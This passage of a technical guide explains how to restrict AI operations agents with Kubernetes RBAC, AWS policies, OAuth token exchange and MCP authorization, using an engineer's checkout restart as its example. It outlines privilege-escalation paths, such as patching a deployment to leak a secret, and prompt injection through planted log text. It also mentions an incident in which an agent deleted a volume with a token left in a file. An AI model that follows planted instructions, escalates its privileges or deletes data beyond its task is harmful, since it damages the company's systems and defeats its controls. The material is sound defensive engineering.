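The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Restarting checkout in staging probably qualifies, but deploying it to production probably doesn't, even though Dana has permission to deploy and could delegate it to an agent whose identity is set up correctly.

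## Writing a role for the agent

Most systems give an identity such as `ops-agent` its permissions through roles. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST published a model of role-based access control in 1992, and a later version became a US standard in 2004. Kubernetes leaves out the part of the model that suits agents best.

### The formal model

The model has four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user can be a person or a program, and a permission pairs an operation with an object, such as (restart, checkout). Two relations link users to permissions by way of roles:

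- UA ⊆ Users × Roles is the user assignment. If (ops-agent, checkout-restarter) is in UA, the agent may take on that role.
- PA ⊆ Permissions × Roles is the permission assignment. If ((restart, checkout), checkout-restarter) is in PA, anyone using the role may restart checkout.

A session s belongs to one user and activates some of that user's roles, so roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}. Its permissions are those of the active roles:

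perms(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}

Sessions are the useful part for agents. Suppose `ops-agent` has one role for restarting checkout and another for deleting volumes for the storage team. When Dana asks for help, the application can open a session with only the restarting role active, so the agent can't delete orders-db. Kubernetes has no such sessions. Every role bound to an account applies to all its requests, so the company would need a separate account for each job. AWS comes closer, because a program assumes one role at a time and receives temporary credentials for it.

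The model also allows a hierarchy, in which r ≥ r′ means role r inherits the permissions of r′. If staging-admin ≥ checkout-restarter, Dana could open a session with only the junior role active and let an agent work in it. This would limit the agent without giving it its own account, though the logs would still show only Dana. Inheritance can also widen a role unexpectedly, since a permission added to a junior role passes to every role above it. Kubernetes builds its standard `view`, `edit` and `admin` roles by collecting rules from any role with a certain label, so an agent with `edit` may gain permissions when somebody installs an extension. It is safer to list an agent's permissions in a role of its own.

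Separation of duty restricts which roles a user can combine. The static form prevents a user from holding two conflicting roles, such as one for proposing production changes and one for approving them. The dynamic form allows a user to hold both but not to activate them in the same session. Agents weaken both forms because Dana and `ops-agent` are separate users in the access-control model. Dana could have the agent propose a change and then approve it herself, without a second person's review. To prevent this, the company has to compare the people behind the two requests, which it can do only if the agent's request identifies the user it is acting for.

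### A Kubernetes role for Dana's job

A Kubernetes role is a list of rules, as Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains. Each rule combines verbs, such as `get` and `delete`, with resources, meaning kinds of object. In Kubernetes, checkout would normally be a deployment, an object that describes the pods a service needs and from which Kubernetes creates them. This role lets an agent find the pods, read their logs and restart checkout:

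```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: staging
  name: checkout-restarter
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

The `namespace` line limits the role to staging. `pods/log` is a subresource, a part of an object that has its own permissions, so an account can have access to pods but not to their logs. The `resourceNames` line restricts the last rule to one deployment. Without it, the agent could change every deployment in staging.

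The role has no effect until a second object, a RoleBinding, attaches it to an account. An administrator should create the binding in staging and attach the role to a service account that only this agent uses. A pod that doesn't specify an account runs under its namespace's default one, so every such pod gets any permissions given to the default account. A ClusterRoleBinding would be a worse mistake because it grants a role across the whole cluster, which may include production.

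Kubernetes has eight common verbs: `get`, `list`, `watch`, `create`, `update`, `patch`, `delete` and `deletecollection`. If Dana has the standard `admin` role in staging, the number of operations on the objects nearest to this job falls from 33 to 5:

| Kind of object | Dana | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pods | 8 | 2 |
| Pod logs | 1 | 1 |
| Deployments | 8 | 2, on checkout only |
| Secrets | 8 | 0 |
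| Volume claims, including orders-db | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 5 |

The agent also loses access to dozens of other object types that Dana can change. But Kubernetes RBAC has no deny rules, so these restrictions hold only as long as no other binding grants the agent more permissions. If somebody later grants a role to all service accounts in the cluster, the agent gets it too.

### Where the role is still too wide

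The log permission covers every service in staging because an administrator can't list checkout's pods under `resourceNames`. Kubernetes gives each pod in a deployment a name with a generated ending, and the names change at every restart. The permission to read pods also lets the agent see their settings, including any password that an engineer typed there instead of storing it as a secret.

A more serious problem is that Kubernetes has no verb for restarting. The usual command, `kubectl rollout restart`, patches the deployment by adding a timestamp to its pod template, and Kubernetes replaces the pods because the template has changed. An agent with permission to add that timestamp can also change the rest of the deployment. It could replace checkout's image (the packaged program that its pods run), set the number of pods to zero or attach other objects to the pods.

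The agent could therefore read a secret that the role appears to withhold. It would patch checkout so that the new pods mount the secret as a file and print it when they start, and then it would read their logs. Both steps are within the five permitted operations. The agent could also mount orders-db and erase its files without deleting the volume, provided the storage system allows the mount. An agent trying to fix checkout is unlikely to do this unprompted, but somebody who plants instructions in a log might ask for it.

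Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* says that anyone who can create workloads in a namespace, such as pods or deployments, can reach the secrets and volumes that pods there can mount. They can also run pods under any service account in the namespace and use its permissions. Patching an existing deployment has the same effect, since Kubernetes creates new pods from the changed template. The guide concludes that boundaries inside a namespace "should be considered weak". If the company moved orders-db and its sensitive secrets to another namespace, checkout's pods could not mount them.

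Changing the role would not close this gap, because RBAC controls who may create a pod but not what they put in its definition (Learnk8s, 2023). An admission policy can control the definition because it inspects an object's new contents. Kubernetes' built-in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can also compare an object before and after a change. A policy for `ops-agent` would reject any change to a deployment except a new restart timestamp. Allowing only this change is safer than listing forbidden ones, because a policy that blocked only new images and new mounts would still let the agent reduce checkout to zero pods.

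Kubernetes also recommends enforcing its Pod Security Standards for principals that a company doesn't fully trust. The standards block privileged pods, which can take over the machine they run on. Even the strictest standard lets a pod mount secrets, though, so Dana's company would still need its own policy for secrets.

The other remedy is a narrower tool. A small service called `restart_checkout` would have the patch permission, construct the patch itself and accept no arguments, and `ops-agent` would have permission only to call it. A similar tool for logs could look up which pods currently belong to checkout and return only their logs. An admission policy can't limit log access this way because admission control doesn't cover reads. These tools have more authority than their caller, so they have to check who is calling. They also add no protection if the agent can find their credentials.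 For an agent with a shell, the admission policy is still worth having because it applies to every request under that identity, including one the agent writes itself.

An agent can also restart checkout by deleting its pods, which the deployment then replaces. The `delete` verb on pods doesn't let the agent set a new image or mount a secret. But pod names change, so, as with logs, the role can't restrict the agent to checkout's pods by name, and the agent could interrupt any service in staging. In staging, this may be the better choice if nobody has time to write a policy.

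### Permissions that lead to others

Several other permissions allow much more than they appear to. Most of these come from Kubernetes' list of escalation risks:

| Permission | What its holder can obtain |
|---|---|
| Create workloads | Secrets and volumes in the namespace, and the permissions of its service accounts |
| `list` or `watch` on secrets | The contents of the secrets, just as with `get` |
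| `bind` on roles | Bindings to roles with permissions the holder lacks |
| `escalate` on roles | New or edited roles with permissions the holder lacks |
| `impersonate` on users | Everything those users can do |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Credentials for existing service accounts |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Commands in every pod on a machine, with no audit log and no admission control |
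| `patch` on a namespace | Looser security rules for its pods, through a changed label |

Kubernetes normally prevents anyone from creating a role with permissions they lack, but the `bind` and `escalate` verbs bypass that protection. A role's verbs alone don't show everything it allows. An administrator who gives an agent `get` on everything, intending read-only access, also lets it run commands through `nodes/proxy`.

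The standard `edit` role lets an operations agent read secrets and run pods under any service account in the namespace, even though it doesn't let the agent change roles. The `view` role excludes secrets because they may contain service account credentials.

### The same job in an AWS account

Suppose checkout ran on an AWS virtual machine and orders-db were an AWS storage volume. AWS has a separate permission for rebooting a machine, `ec2:RebootInstances`, which doesn't allow changes to what the machine runs. Amazon's container service, ECS, would have the patch problem again, because the operation that restarts a service can also switch it to different code.

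An AWS role has its own policy, which lists what it allows. Around that policy, a company can place several others:

- A permissions boundary is a ceiling that a security team sets on a role. It grants nothing by itself, and the role's permissions are the intersection of its policy and the boundary.
- A session policy narrows one set of temporary credentials.
- An explicit deny is a statement, in any of these policies, that overrides every permission to the contrary.
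- A condition makes a statement apply only to some requests, for example those for machines with the tag "production".

AWS (2025) documents the order in which it evaluates them:

1. If any applicable policy contains an explicit deny for the request, AWS refuses it.
2. Resource control policies, which limit access to resources across an organization, must allow the request.
3. Service control policies, which limit an organization's principals, must allow it.
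4. A resource-based policy, attached to the object itself, may grant access.
5. The role's own policy must allow the request, unless the resource-based policy has already granted it.
6. The permissions boundary must allow it, if there is one.
7. The session policy must allow it, if there is one.

Suppose the operations agent's role covers several teams' work, so its own policy lets it read logs, reboot machines and delete volumes. The boundary allows the same operations. A service control policy denies agents any change to production, and the session policy for Dana's job allows only reading checkout's logs and rebooting its machine in staging.

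| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Reboot checkout's machine in staging | Allowed |
| Reboot checkout's machine in production | Refused at step 1, by the explicit deny |
| Read a secret | Refused at step 5, because the role's policy doesn't allow it |
| Delete orders-db | Refused at step 7, because the session policy doesn't allow it |

The order seldom affects the result, since a request normally has to pass every layer. Resource-based policies are the exception. Secrets in AWS can have such policies, and if one grants access directly to the agent's session, AWS allows the read even if the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy all omit it. If the secret's policy grants access to the role instead, the boundary and session policy must still allow the read, but the role's own policy doesn't have to. An explicit deny overrides both kinds of grant, so Dana's company should explicitly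 deny agents access to secrets rather than just leave that permission out of their policies.

The program that assumes a role also attaches the session policy, so an agent that can reach the underlying credential could assume the role again without the policy. To prevent this, application code outside the agent's reach has to assume the role. Commercial coding assistants often give a company no place to add such code. For those, AWS recommends a separate role with a boundary and a tag such as `Usage: Agent` that lets the security team find every agent role in its accounts.

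Some AWS permissions also let their holder gain others. One is `iam:PassRole`, which lets its holder assign an existing role to a new machine. An agent that has this permission and can start machines can gain the permissions of a more powerful role.

### Can a policy recognize an agent's request?

Policies can recognize some requests from agents. For example, AWS's managed MCP servers add two condition keys to each request. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. The caller can't forge these keys. A company that runs its own MCP server can attach session tags instead, but the server's code sets them, so they are only as trustworthy as that code.

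Policies that use these keys are easy to get wrong. An early AWS post gave an example policy meant to allow operations on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, through the EKS MCP server but not through the general one. Its deny statement applied whenever `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` differed from the EKS server's name. A request that Dana sends directly lacks that key, and AWS counts a missing key as different, so the statement would have blocked her too. A later AWS post corrects the example by adding a condition that limits the deny statement to requests that came through an MCP server. Policies can also stop working when a provider changes its design. According to AWS's troubleshooting guide, deny statements that use the older action `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` now have no effect.

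A request through Google Cloud's MCP servers needs one permission to call the tool and another for the underlying operation. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives an example policy that denies every tool not marked read-only, including tools with no mark. Such conditions on tools apply only to the permission for calling them, so they don't affect requests to the service's ordinary API. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces general availability of allow and deny policies for agents with their own identities. Because these policies apply to the identity, they should work whichever way the agent sends a request.

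Microsoft blocks many powerful roles for agent identities in Entra, its directory of users and programs. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) found no restriction on assigning an agent roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including Owner, the broadest role there. The block covers administration of the directory, but an operations agent mostly needs access to servers and storage, which Azure roles control.

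Administrators can also label agents in Entra, and Microsoft gives an example policy that blocks agents labelled as handling confidential data. Entradiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that a policy aimed at an agent's identity does not cover requests the agent makes on a user's behalf. The arrangement that suits Dana relies on such requests. The user is the subject of their tokens, so the policies for users apply instead.

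AWS announced its own agent identities on 1 December 2026. Every agent and sub-agent will receive a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes Amazon's aim of giving an agent "no more access than the person it's working for", which is part of the intersection rule. The same source adds that AWS has not yet documented how these identities will relate to existing roles.

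### Deriving a role from logs and testing it

An administrator who doesn't know which permissions an agent needs can log its activity to find out. The Kubernetes documentation describes a method for companies moving from an older, permissive system to role-based access control (RBAC). The cluster runs both authorizers, and the old one still allows requests that RBAC refuses. With detailed logging turned on, the server records each refusal, and the administrator adds permissions until the refusals stop. The administrator can then remove the old authorizer. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer similarly drafts a policy from a role's recorded activity.

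The method works well for a program that does the same thing each night, but an agent's log shows only what the agent happened to try. If the agent read a secret during the trial, the draft role will include access to secrets. If it never encountered an expired password or a failing cache, the role will omit the permissions those cases require. It is best to treat the log as a list of candidate permissions and have a person remove any that the job doesn't justify. Running the trial in a disposable copy of staging avoids giving the agent broad permissions where they could do harm.

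Logs can also be incomplete. Operations that go through AWS's MCP servers count as "data events", which AWS records only if the customer turns on logging for them. A role drafted from logs without those events could omit permissions the agent needs for most of its work.

Another approach is to draft the policy from the application's code. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* describes IAM Policy Autopilot, an AWS tool that analyzes an application and helps a coding assistant draft the application's policy. It would suit the `restart_checkout` service, whose code contains every call the service can make, but it can't do the same for an agent with a shell, which can make calls that aren't in its code.

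Once a role exists, an administrator can query it before any agent uses it. KodeKloud's *Kubernetes and Cloud Native Associate* course teaches the command `kubectl auth can-i`, which reports whether an account may perform an operation. For Dana's agent, assuming its account is in a namespace called `agents`, a query would look like this:

```
kubectl auth can-i delete persistentvolumeclaims/orders-db \
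  --namespace staging \
  --as system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
```

The answer should be "no". It should also be "no" for reading secrets, patching any other deployment and doing anything in production, and "yes" for patching checkout. Running these queries after every change to the cluster's roles would reveal a new binding that had widened the agent's access. But each query covers a single operation, so the command reports that the agent can't read secrets even though the agent could obtain one by patching checkout and reading the logs. The command also doesn't evaluate admission policies, so the policy that limits patches needs its own test, with a real patch that the server should reject.

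### What roles cannot express

The number of roles grows quickly when each one is narrow. If a company has 30 services in two environments and wants separate roles for reading logs, restarting and deploying, it needs 30 × 2 × 3 = 180 roles. A further distinction, such as whether the agent may act outside working hours, doubles the number. Security engineers call this role explosion, and administrators facing it are tempted to merge roles until each is broad again.

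Roles also remain in force after the work is done. A Kubernetes RoleBinding has no expiry date, so Dana's agent can still restart checkout next month unless somebody removes the binding. Deleting the agent may not be enough, because according to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions still bound to that name. This matters for a company that creates and discards agents under standard names. AWS's temporary credentials expire, but a program that is allowed to assume the role can obtain new ones.

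Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids much of the multiplication of roles. An administrator writes a condition on the attributes of the caller, the object, the operation and the circumstances instead of listing permissions. In AWS, one statement can allow a session to reboot any machine whose `service` tag matches the session's own. The application sets the session's tag to "checkout" when it assumes the role for Dana's job, and the same role works for the other 29 services. Another condition could compare environments, and a third could set a time limit.

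The tags then determine who can do what, so permission to edit tags is another permission that an agent can use to gain more. An agent that can relabel machines could mark a production machine as staging and then reboot it. The table of escalation risks includes patching namespaces for the same reason, since Kubernetes reads a namespace's security level from its labels.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) derives permissions from recorded connections between principals and objects. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, write each connection as a triple of object, relation and subject. The triples form a graph, and the system answers a request with a membership test:

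Check(u, ℓ, o) ⟺ u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

Here Users(o, ℓ) is the set of principals that have relation ℓ to object o, either directly or through other objects. Dana's job needs three triples:

- (staging, administrator, Dana)
- (checkout, environment, staging)
- (checkout, restarter, ops-agent), valid until 15:00

A rule could let an agent restart a service for a user if the user administers the service's environment and the agent is currently a restarter of that service. When an agent tries to restart checkout for Dana, the system follows the link from checkout to its environment, staging, and confirms that Dana administers it. The system then looks for the triple that makes the agent a restarter of checkout. If Dana leaves the team, an administrator removes her triple, and every agent working for her loses access to staging's services. Dana's authority covers a new service as soon as the service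 is linked to staging.

The time limit on the agent's triple is a condition that the system evaluates at each check. Such conditions are a feature of OpenFGA, which Ibrahim and Li build on. OpenFGA also supports grants that end after a set number of turns or that only one agent can use. Ibrahim and Li apply their delegation rules in addition to a company's existing policy. A request has to satisfy both, so the new rules can only narrow access. However, somebody has to keep the graph accurate, because an out-of-date link can grant access just as a forgotten role does.

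Attributes and relationships can describe the circumstances of a request in detail, but the purpose of the request is harder to describe. Dana's company could require every restart to include an incident number. If the model supplies the number, text planted in a log can cause it to supply one for an unrelated restart. If application code takes the number from Dana's request, the server can confirm that the agent is working on her incident, but it can't determine whether this restart will help resolve it.

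## Issuing a delegated token with OAuth 2.0

A role for `ops-agent` applies no matter who asks for its help. Under a delegated identity, each request must also show that the agent is working for Dana. OAuth 2.0 lets her approve this without giving the agent her password.

An OAuth exchange has four parties. Dana is the resource owner, the person whose access the agent would use. The application that runs the agent is the client. An authorization server, usually part of the company's login system, gets Dana's approval and issues an access token. The resource server receives that token with each request and decides whether to carry out the request. For this job, the resource server is the MCP server that offers tools for reading logs and restarting services.

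### How Dana approves the agent

When a user is present to delegate, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's authorization code flow. For Dana it would go like this:

1. The application generates a random secret, called a verifier, and keeps it. It then opens the authorization server's page in Dana's browser. The page's address includes the application's identifier, the scopes it wants, the MCP server it wants to call and a hash of the verifier.
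2. Dana logs in, preferably with a passkey, which a fake login page can't capture. The authorization server shows her what the application wants, and she approves.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code, a short string that works once.
4. The application sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server. It also proves its own identity, for example with the SPIFFE certificate that its platform gave it.
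5. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.

The browser carries only the code, and a thief who intercepts it can't redeem it without the verifier. This check is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Dana's password goes only to the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it disclose them.

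The resulting token identifies the client that requested it and names Dana as its subject. If the client is the agent, the token identifies both Dana and the agent. But if a company runs several agents inside one application, the client's identifier doesn't show which agent is acting. The token may also grant more access than this job needs.

### Exchanging it for a token that names the agent

Token exchange can fix both problems. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a version in which the application sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Dana, for whom the agent will act, and the actor token represents `ops-agent`, which will use the new token. The application also specifies the scopes it wants and the service it intends to call.

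The authorization server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. Dana's token can contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for her. The server can compare this claim with the actor token. The server then issues a token with Dana as the subject and `ops-agent` in an `act` claim. If the application sends only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties, as delegation requires.

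The application should ask for a token for one service at a time. Jones and colleagues interpret a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every combination:

rights requested = scopes × services

If the application requests "read logs" and "restart" on both the staging and production servers, that makes four permissions, although Dana's job needs two.

The specification lets a company decide whether the application must authenticate itself during the exchange. The company should require this, because otherwise anyone who steals Dana's token can trade it for others. The exchange creates no lasting connection between the old token and the new one, so if Dana's token is revoked, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it.

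### A decoded token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of readable fields and a signature. Dana's agent might receive one with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://ops-mcp.staging.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ops-agent" },
  "client_id": "ops-console",
  "scope": "checkout.logs.read checkout.restart",
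  "iat": 1796136300,
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "jti": "7f3c21",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server that issued the token. The MCP server uses that server's public key to check the signature. |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token. Others should reject it. |
| `sub` | The subject, Dana, on whose behalf the request comes. |
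| `act` | The actor, `ops-agent`, which is making the request. |
| `client_id` | The application that requested the token. |
| `scope` | The kinds of access the token allows, as labels that the company has defined. |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts from 14:45 to 15:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. |
| `jti` | An identifier for this token, which a log can record without storing the token itself. |
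| `cnf` | A hash of the public key whose private half the sender must hold. |

The signature doesn't hide the contents, so anyone who obtains the token can read Dana's address in it.

To apply the intersection rule, the MCP server looks up U, the permissions of the user identified by `sub`, and A, the permissions of the agent identified by `act`. The token's scopes only roughly represent T, the set of actions the task calls for, since `checkout.restart` doesn't limit how often the agent may restart checkout or for what reason. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry more detail. The authorization server can compute the intersection before it issues the token, but the MCP server should still check Dana's permissions at each call.

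A service that reads `sub` but ignores `act` will treat this token as Dana's own and record her as the person who restarted checkout. When one agent passes work to another, nested `act` claims can record the earlier actors.

### Limiting what a thief can do with the token

An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who copies it, wherever a service will accept it, until it expires. Three measures reduce this risk, and each leaves something open:

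| Measure | What it limits | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707), which set `aud` | The recipient | Use the token at the staging MCP server |
| DPoP (RFC 9449), which sets `cnf` | The holder | Use the token after also gaining control of the private key |
| A short lifetime, set in `exp` | The duration | Use the token before 15:00 |

A resource indicator is the address of the intended service, which the application includes when it asks for a token. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) takes more work. The application creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. For every request, the application signs a proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The MCP server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one in `cnf`. The proof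 doesn't cover the request body, where MCP puts the tool's arguments, so it shows that the sender holds the key but isn't tied to a particular restart.

A short lifetime is the simplest of the three, and Kasselman and colleagues regard it as an alternative to revoking tokens explicitly. If an investigation outlasts the token, the application can use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens, but a thief who gets the refresh token can do the same. For applications that can't keep their own credentials confidential, such as those on a laptop, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the application uses it.

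In the PocketOS deletion, an audience limit would not have helped, because the agent used the token at the service it was for. A 15-minute lifetime would almost certainly have prevented the deletion, since the token had been sitting in a file. DPoP would have prevented it too, unless the private key was in a file the agent could read. None of the three would have helped if the agent had received the token for its task and then decided to delete the volume, because it would have been the legitimate holder, calling the intended service before the token expired.

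### From scopes to Kubernetes and AWS permissions

Kubernetes and AWS authorize requests using their own roles and policies, not OAuth scopes, so a token's narrow scopes may not limit what an agent can do there. Suppose an administrator configures Kubernetes to accept tokens from the company's login system and to take the username from `sub`, which is a common way to let engineers log in. Dana's agent then sends the cluster a token with the right audience and the same two scopes. Kubernetes checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, identifies the caller as Dana and applies her staging administrator role. It ignores `scope` and `act`. The agent could therefore delete orders-db, even though the token's scopes cover only reading logs and a restart.

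Either a component in front of Kubernetes has to enforce the token's scopes, or a component has to translate them into a credential that Kubernetes itself will restrict. Kasselman and colleagues allow for both. They expect services to use tokens alongside role-based and other authorization systems, and they describe tools that exchange the token they receive for another.

To enforce the scopes, Dana's company would put the check in the MCP server that offers the `restart_checkout` tool. When a call arrives, that server would:

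1. verify the token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and key;
2. require the scope `checkout.restart`;
3. confirm that Dana still administers staging and that company policy lets `ops-agent` restart services;
4. restart checkout using its own Kubernetes service account, which has permission to patch that one deployment.

The agent never receives a Kubernetes credential. But Kubernetes records only the MCP server's account, so the server has to log Dana, `ops-agent` and the token's identifier to make the restart traceable to her. The server's account also needs enough permissions for every tool the server offers. If step 2 or 3 has a bug, the server becomes a confused deputy.

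To translate the scopes, the company would run a broker, a service that accepts the OAuth token and returns a native credential. The agent would then call the infrastructure directly. The broker needs a table like this one:

| Scope | In Kubernetes | In AWS |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout.logs.read` | A service account that may read pod logs in staging | A session policy that allows reading checkout's logs |
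| `checkout.restart` | A service account that may read and patch the checkout deployment | A session policy that allows rebooting checkout's machine |

For AWS, the broker can write a session policy for the token's combination of scopes and attach tags identifying Dana and the agent. For Kubernetes, somebody has to create the accounts beforehand. If each combination of n scopes gets its own account, the company needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 3 for two scopes but 1,023 for ten. The broker could avoid this by returning a separate credential for each scope.

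Translation can also make a permission last longer. A Kubernetes service account token requested this way lasts at least ten minutes, and credentials for an assumed AWS role last at least fifteen. An OAuth token with one minute left can turn into an AWS credential that works for fifteen minutes, and canceling Dana's OAuth grant won't revoke that credential.

For the restart on Kubernetes, enforcement in the MCP server is better, because a translated credential would include the overly broad `patch` permission. Translation would work well if checkout ran on an AWS virtual machine, where rebooting has its own permission.

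The broker's table is itself a policy, and errors in it are hard to see. If somebody maps `checkout.restart` to the standard `edit` role, Dana will still see a request to approve a restart on the consent screen. The broker also needs permission to create service account tokens, which is on Kubernetes' list of escalation risks, so an administrator should limit that permission to the accounts in the table.

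### The MCP rules

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 applies much of this to agents' tools. Its *Authorization* specification makes authorization optional, but a server that offers it over HTTP should follow the specification. A server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its environment instead. If Dana starts one on her laptop, it may pick up her Kubernetes login, and none of the rules about audiences or scopes will apply.

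When an agent's application first calls a protected server without a token, the server returns a 401 response that points to a document naming the authorization server. The response should also list the scopes the request needs. The application then takes Dana through the authorization code flow. It must use PKCE and include the MCP server's address as a resource indicator.

Every MCP server has to reject tokens that weren't issued for it. Suppose Dana's agent also uses a ticketing server run by another company. Without this rule, a dishonest operator there could use the agent's token to restart services in staging. The staging server prevents this by rejecting the token, because its audience is wrong. Applications must send the resource indicator even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. If that server issues a token without an audience, the MCP server has to verify in some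 other way that the token was meant for it.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it receives. If the staging server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token for that service. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding an anti-pattern because it exposes the token to theft at every service along the way. A server can still break this rule, so the ticketing example depends on the staging server's own check.

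Most of this is ordinary OAuth practice. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. One of the six requires applications to check which authorization server sent a response, so that a malicious server can't trick them into sending it an authorization code issued by a legitimate server.

### Why the token grows during a session

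An agent that starts with few scopes will sometimes need more. If it makes a call that its token doesn't cover, the MCP server returns a 403 listing the scopes the operation requires, and the application requests a new token from the authorization server. In MCP, this is called step-up authorization. The MCP server may choose the required scopes based on the call's arguments, so restarting checkout in production can require different scopes from restarting it in staging.

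Before the July revision, the specification didn't make clear whether new scopes should replace the old ones. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tested the official TypeScript example client with a server from his employer, the software company WunderGraph. The client began with `employees:read`. When it tried to update a record, the server required `employees:write`, and the client got a token with that scope alone. Its next request needed `employees:read`, so it asked for that scope and lost `employees:write`. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for approval each time.

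The revision fixes the loop by having the client add the new scopes to those it already had. If S₀ is the initial set and Cᵢ is the set in the server's i-th refusal, then after n refusals the client requests

Sₙ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

A union never removes anything, so the set can only stay the same or grow. In Dana's case, the session might go like this:

| Step | Scope the step needs | Scopes in the token |
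|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's logs | `checkout.logs.read` | `checkout.logs.read` |
| Read the cache's logs | `cache.logs.read` | Both log scopes |
| Restart checkout | `checkout.restart` | Both log scopes and `checkout.restart` |
| Read checkout's logs again | `checkout.logs.read` | Both log scopes and `checkout.restart` |

The last step needs one scope, but the token has three. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs by then, the agent can follow it and still has permission to restart checkout. A restart in staging does little harm, but if Dana had earlier approved deleting an old volume, that scope would still be in the token, and it might cover more than the volume she had in mind.

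The specification is inconsistent about which old scopes to keep. One passage refers to scopes previously granted, but the step-by-step procedure uses those previously *requested*. A client that follows the procedure could ask again for a scope Dana had refused, in the same list as one she wants to approve, and she would have to notice it a second time.

The initial set of scopes can also be too large. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests everything in the server's published list of supported scopes. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but a developer could easily read "supported" as meaning every scope the server accepts.

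OAuth lets an application ask for fewer scopes when it uses a refresh token, so the application could get a token with a single scope for each call. This limits what a thief can do with any one stolen token. It doesn't restrain a misled agent, because the application will fetch whichever scope the next tool call needs. Restraining the agent requires ending the approval itself, for example by having the application discard `checkout.restart` once checkout is running, so that the agent has to ask Dana again.

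### When the employer decides

An employee who uses ten Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers may have to approve ten connections, and the security team can't control which ones she approves. Enterprise-managed authorization, an MCP extension, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles its employees' logins. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Okta was the first identity provider to support it.

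Dana logs in to the agent's application with her company account. The application asks the identity provider for a signed statement of her identity, intended for the MCP server's authorization server. The identity provider grants or refuses the request based on her groups, her role and conditions set by an administrator. The application then exchanges the statement for an access token in a single request, without redirecting her browser. According to Anthropic's instructions for server developers, there is also no consent page for each connection. The service still controls its own tokens. For example, Atlassian, which has the extension in private beta, validates the identity provider's statement and then issues its own scoped token.

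This lets an administrator remove a departing employee's access in one place, and it prevents Dana from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But she no longer approves anything specific to this job. According to the announcement, access follows users' existing groups and roles, which supplies U but not T. Unless the application asks for only two scopes, Dana's agent could receive permission to do everything that staging administrators may do through that server.

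The loss is smaller than it may seem, because a consent screen is poor evidence that someone approved a task. It shows a list of labels, usually before the agent has found out what it needs, and people who see many of these screens stop reading them. The company still needs another way to limit the token to the task. For unusually broad requests, Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the authorization server ask the user directly, for example through a phone notification. They don't accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization.

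### A richer credential

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a delegation credential to OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. The credential would contain the agent's identity and properties, the permissions the user has delegated and the contexts in which they apply, information about the user, and signatures. A service could use it to verify that its caller is an AI agent, identify the person the agent is acting for, and confirm that this person granted it the necessary permissions.

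An invented medical case illustrates the value of including extra information about an agent in its credential. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The agent can process only text, so it makes a recommendation without taking a specialist's video into account. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have referred the video to a person for review.

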